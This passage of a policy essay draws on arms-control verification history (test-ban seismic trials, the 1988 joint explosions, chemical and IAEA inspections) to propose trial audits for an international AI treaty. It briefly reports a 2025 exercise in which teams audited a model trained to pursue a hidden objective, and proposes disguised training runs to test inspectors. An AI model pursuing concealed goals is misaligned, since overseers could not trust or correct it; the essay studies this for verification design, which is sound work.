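Many people will also fear that governments would abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. This is a good argument if superintelligence is coming soon, but it is much less reassuring to a researcher whose government would immediately use the new powers against critics, whether or not superintelligence ever arrived. The draft's commentary suggests narrow powers and multilateral control as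 safeguards, but each government would enforce the research ban at home.

The clause on "protective actions" is the hardest to defend. If any country, including one that never joined, seems about to build superintelligence, the earlier draft lets parties sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort and bars other parties from retaliating. The revised draft also gathers chips into declared facilities, partly because those would be easier to disable.

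The threat of force is consistent with the belief that superintelligence will kill everyone, but it gives every government a reason to leave some chips off its list, and the agreement depends on those lists being complete. The worked design would instead forbid attacks on declared sites, as India and Pakistan do for their nuclear installations, because a body that exists to give warning needs honest declarations more than the threat of force.

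## Testing a design before adoption and revising it afterwards

The worked design assumes that inspectors who visit a site in breach will uncover the breach 70 per cent of the time. That figure is a guess, because it can't be derived from principles and no earlier body has inspected data centres. To test it, somebody will have to hide a training run in a data centre, send inspectors in and see whether they find it.

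Governments tried out parts of three arms control systems before adopting them. The IAEA's safeguards developed mostly after adoption, as events exposed their gaps.

### Rehearsing the nuclear test ban

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool earthquake recordings to detect underground nuclear tests. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two Swedish researchers had concluded from an earlier meeting that occasional gatherings of experts would never produce anything concrete. The group was preparing for a treaty that came twenty years later.

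For two months in 1984, 75 seismic stations in 37 countries sent basic readings over the network that weather services use. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, turned the readings into lists of events. According to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismological institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, the exercise showed a need for better equipment and common standards.

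In 1991 the group ran a more ambitious test, with sixty stations taking part for 42 days. Forty-seven of them sent recordings of the waves as well as basic readings, and four centres analysed the same data. Having several centres probably appealed to both superpowers, since neither had to rely on the other's analysis. But only about 40 per cent of the events on the final list had been on all four centres' lists, according to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). More than half of the reported signals matched no event. Merging the four lists was so complicated that the group decided a single centre would be better, according to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*.

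That single centre opened in Arlington and began continuous operation in January 1995, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the treaty. It had about 50 staff and cost the United States roughly $30 million a year. It published a list of events every day, except for one week in May 1995 when its database failed. *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) reported after the first year that the centre needed a full backup for its essential equipment, and that recruiting countries had taken much longer than expected. Many had needed money or technical help to join.

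The treaty that opened for signature in September 1996 provides for one data centre. A week after the signing opened, the organisers changed the trial network to match the treaty's list of stations (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996). The software went to Vienna, where the treaty organisation's own centre took over in February 2000.

These tests showed that the system could collect and analyse data, but not that it could detect a nuclear test that a country was trying to hide. The data came mainly from natural earthquakes. In 1991, after 15 years of work, the group had still not addressed how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, although it called this crucial in its report. The treaty's network later detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, though it was still incomplete. This is better evidence, but North Korea announced its tests rather than trying to hide them.

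A working network also did not persuade every country to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has still not entered into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*.

### Two explosions in 1988

The 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons remained unratified because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how to measure an explosion. In 1987, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* explains that they agreed each country would set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site and let the other measure it there.

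The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, eight months after the two leaders agreed to the experiment at a summit, according to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). The second followed on 14 September at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans wanted both sides to use a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and engineers estimate the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortens.

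The two explosions had similar yields, but a station in Norway recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the American one and 6.9 for the Soviet one. The scale is logarithmic, so the Soviet waves were about 60 times as large. Geology explains most of the difference, because the hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves. An analyst who applied a formula that worked in Nevada to Soviet tests would therefore have wrongly suspected cheating. Ringdal and colleagues had developed a method based on a different type of wave, and its estimate for the Soviet explosion was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

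In 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed on-site measurement of the larger tests and used seismic stations. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment with the treaty's ratification that December. It surely helped, though relations between the superpowers were also improving quickly. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), issued on the day of the second explosion, declared that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive. The statement is weak evidence, because the US government favored CORRTEX and nobody had had time to study the results. The Soviet government's acceptance of on-site measurement two years later is stronger evidence.

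The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before the ratification, so there were no more Soviet tests to measure.

### Trial inspections for the chemical weapons treaty

Starting in 1988, more than a dozen governments held trial inspections at chemical plants on their own territory and reported the results to the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva. Inspectors could usually verify what a plant was making by examining its equipment and records and taking a few samples, but companies worried about their trade secrets. The convention has an annex on confidentiality and provides for detailed agreements on how inspectors will work at particular sites.

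Britain also held practice challenge inspections at its own military bases. The United States had asked in 1984 for inspections anywhere and at any time, then had second thoughts, as it had in the INF talks. The British exercises suggested that a host could protect its secrets and still admit inspectors by covering sensitive equipment, logging off its computers and letting inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of opening every door. All three techniques appear in the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access.

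The trials tested what happens once inspectors arrive at the gate, but not whether any government would request a challenge inspection. The organisers scheduled the practice inspections, so no government had to decide to request one. That decision turned out to matter most, because apparently no government has ever requested a challenge inspection.

### How IAEA safeguards grew

The IAEA started without general rules for inspections, so in 1959 it had to devise arrangements for a single case, three tonnes of Canadian uranium for a research reactor in Japan. Its first general rules, in 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. As countries began to build large power reactors, and after the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to safeguards in 1963, the agency extended the rules to large reactors in 1964, to plants that extract plutonium in 1966 and to fuel factories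 in 1968. But the rules applied only to items that a state had placed under safeguards, so the state could run another reactor next door without inspection.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty changed this by requiring states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. It entered into force in 1970, and a committee of governments wrote the model agreement in less than a year. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries worried about their commercial secrets, so the agreement limited routine inspections to certain "strategic points" in declared plants. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere but hardly ever did.

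The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards system missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, even though some of it was housed in buildings on a site that inspectors visited regularly. After the discovery in 1991, the agency's board reaffirmed its right to carry out special inspections. When the agency invoked this right in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

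In the same year the agency began a reform programme that it meant to finish in two years. It tested new methods in countries that volunteered, including Sweden and Canada, and found that wiping a surface with a cloth could pick up traces of undeclared nuclear work. The agency could introduce some measures at once under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority, and the board did not approve the Additional Protocol until May 1997. Under the protocol, states report on related activities such as making centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice.

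Each state decides for itself whether to accept the protocol. Ten years later, fewer than 100 had brought it into force. More than 140 now have, but Egypt and Brazil had not joined by 2025.

The agency also began to evaluate each state as a whole instead of checking its plants one by one. Under the old method, inspectors spent much of their time in countries with many plants, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, although few people suspected those countries of anything. Russia objected that the agency might now treat countries differently for political reasons or because of claims by foreign spies. The argument lasted until 2014, when the agency promised to base its approach on objective factors.

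### Ways of changing the rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency could improve its safeguards without amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its board had the authority to approve new model agreements. Letting a board make rules this way is usually quicker than negotiating a new treaty. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, can adopt a safety standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless most member states object, though a country that can't or won't comply need only notify the others.

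Technical annexes keep a treaty's details separate from its main commitments. According to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the treaty's protocol has two annexes, one listing the monitoring stations and the other giving the criteria for screening out natural events. Any party can block an amendment to the treaty itself by voting against it, but many technical changes pass automatically if nobody objects within 90 days.

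The chemical weapons treaty has a similar procedure. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and the treaty's lists of chemicals did not include this family of poisons. Member states added it in November 2019, the first change ever made to the lists. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

Review conferences give governments a deadline for considering changes but don't oblige them to agree on any. The reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2015 and 2022 both ended without a joint document. An expiry clause puts more pressure on governments, because the agreement ends if they do nothing. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has no expiry date, although a party can leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban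 Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) explains.

Critics of starting small fear that a weak first version will become permanent. Governments that like weak rules can block stronger ones, and everyone else may relax because a body exists. The IAEA's history partly supports them. The limits set in 1971 lasted for a generation, until the discovery of a secret bomb programme led to their removal. If an AI body also needed a scandal before its rules could be strengthened, that scandal could be a catastrophe.

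Yet the agency did become much stronger, and when Iraq exposed the gap, it already had inspectors, laboratories and a board that could act. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate to reform. Holding out for a strong first version may leave the world with nothing, so the critics' point is a better argument for choosing the default carefully. Under the worked design, the threshold falls every year unless both powers agree to stop it, so a government that wants weaker rules has to persuade the other power. The design's three-year term is riskier, because either power could let the whole agreement lapse, much as the INF Treaty's inspection rights did.

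### Set against the pace of AI

The worked design relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the time some of these processes took.

| Process | Time | Compute needed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment, from summit to second explosion | 9 months | Under a half |
| Novichok agents, from attack to new rule | 27 months | A twelfth |
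| Joint Verification Experiment, from summit to ratified treaty | 3 years | A twenty-seventh |
| Additional Protocol, from the discoveries in Iraq to the board's approval | 6 years | About 1/730 |

At the same rate, the reduction would be more than three-billion-fold over the twenty years from the founding of the Group of Scientific Experts to the test ban treaty, but that is too far to extrapolate any trend. If a treaty set an AI threshold in 2026 and revised it as fast as IAEA safeguards were revised after Iraq, the threshold would be useless long before the revision.

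Testing a system need not take twenty years. In 1988, when two leaders wanted an answer, their scientists produced one within months. The 1991 test took six weeks. The group met only once or twice a year, made every decision by consensus and spent much of the time waiting for governments to want a treaty. Once they did, negotiations took less than three years, and the diplomats could rely on a network that already worked.

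Building the full organisation takes longer than either testing or negotiating. By late 2021, 25 years after the UN adopted the test ban treaty, 303 of its 337 monitoring facilities had passed certification. An AI body would need chip registers and trained inspectors, but it could prepare both before anyone signed a treaty, and it would not have to put sensors on remote islands.

### What an AI trial could test now

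Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI equivalent of each. The agency compares what a state reports, what its own inspectors find, and information from other sources such as news and scientific papers. Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

- A public database of information about AI models and hardware gets a high rating for feasibility. The IAEA's version collects new items automatically twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking them. AI researchers could build one without any government's permission.
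- Voluntary reports by companies, for example on incidents and outside audits, get a medium rating because they depend on the companies' goodwill.
- A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre gets a low rating, because no international body exists that could demand it.

These ratings are one researcher's judgments about adopting the tools, and they don't apply to testing them. Governments practised chemical inspections years before the OPCW existed. One willing company and one government institute could try out a hardware inventory now, and would learn more about verification from it than from the database, which would miss any project that nobody mentioned in public.

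Belfield proposes five steps towards an international AI agency and puts trial audits of data centres last, after governments have developed safeguards and begun to monitor compliance. The Group of Scientific Experts tested earlier, and its 1991 trial ruled out using several seismic data centres before negotiators had decided how many to have. Trial audits for AI should also come early, so that negotiators can use the results before they settle the agency's design.

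In 2025 government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Britain and several other countries jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. China did not take part. The institutes were mostly learning how to run such tests consistently, which the seismologists also had to learn first. A useful next step would be to repeat the 1991 test with AI, having several institutes examine the same model without conferring and then counting how often they agreed.

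The organisers of a trial could also test inspectors on a model with a hidden property that the organisers already know. In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams discovered the objective, but the fourth, which had only an ordinary user's access, did not. This suggests that a trial could help settle how much access inspectors need.

To test inspections of data centres, the operator could run ordinary work on most days and a disguised training run on others. Inspectors would receive only the logs and power readings that the treaty would give them, plus a visit. If they found 14 of 20 disguised runs, the measured detection rate would be 70 per cent, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 46 and 88 per cent. At rates in that range, 20 visits a quarter in the worked design would have a 34 to 58 per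 cent chance of catching at least one of two cheats. A hundred attempts with the same 70 per cent result would narrow the range for the true rate to about 60 to 79 per cent. The organisers should also count false alarms on the ordinary days. Ringdal advises planning the evaluation before building the system and assigning the evaluation to experts who do not run the system.

A trial inspection would probably overstate how well inspectors can detect violations. No government would use its best method of concealment in front of a rival, and a trial at a known data centre doesn't test whether inspectors can find a secret one. Companies could hold the first trials in their own countries, as the chemical industry did, before the United States and China each opened one site to the other.

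A trial should also cover the decision to send inspectors in, which the chemical exercises skipped. The organisers could give American and Chinese officials an ambiguous power reading from an invented site, start the five-day period for an explanation, and see whether anyone would order an inspection.
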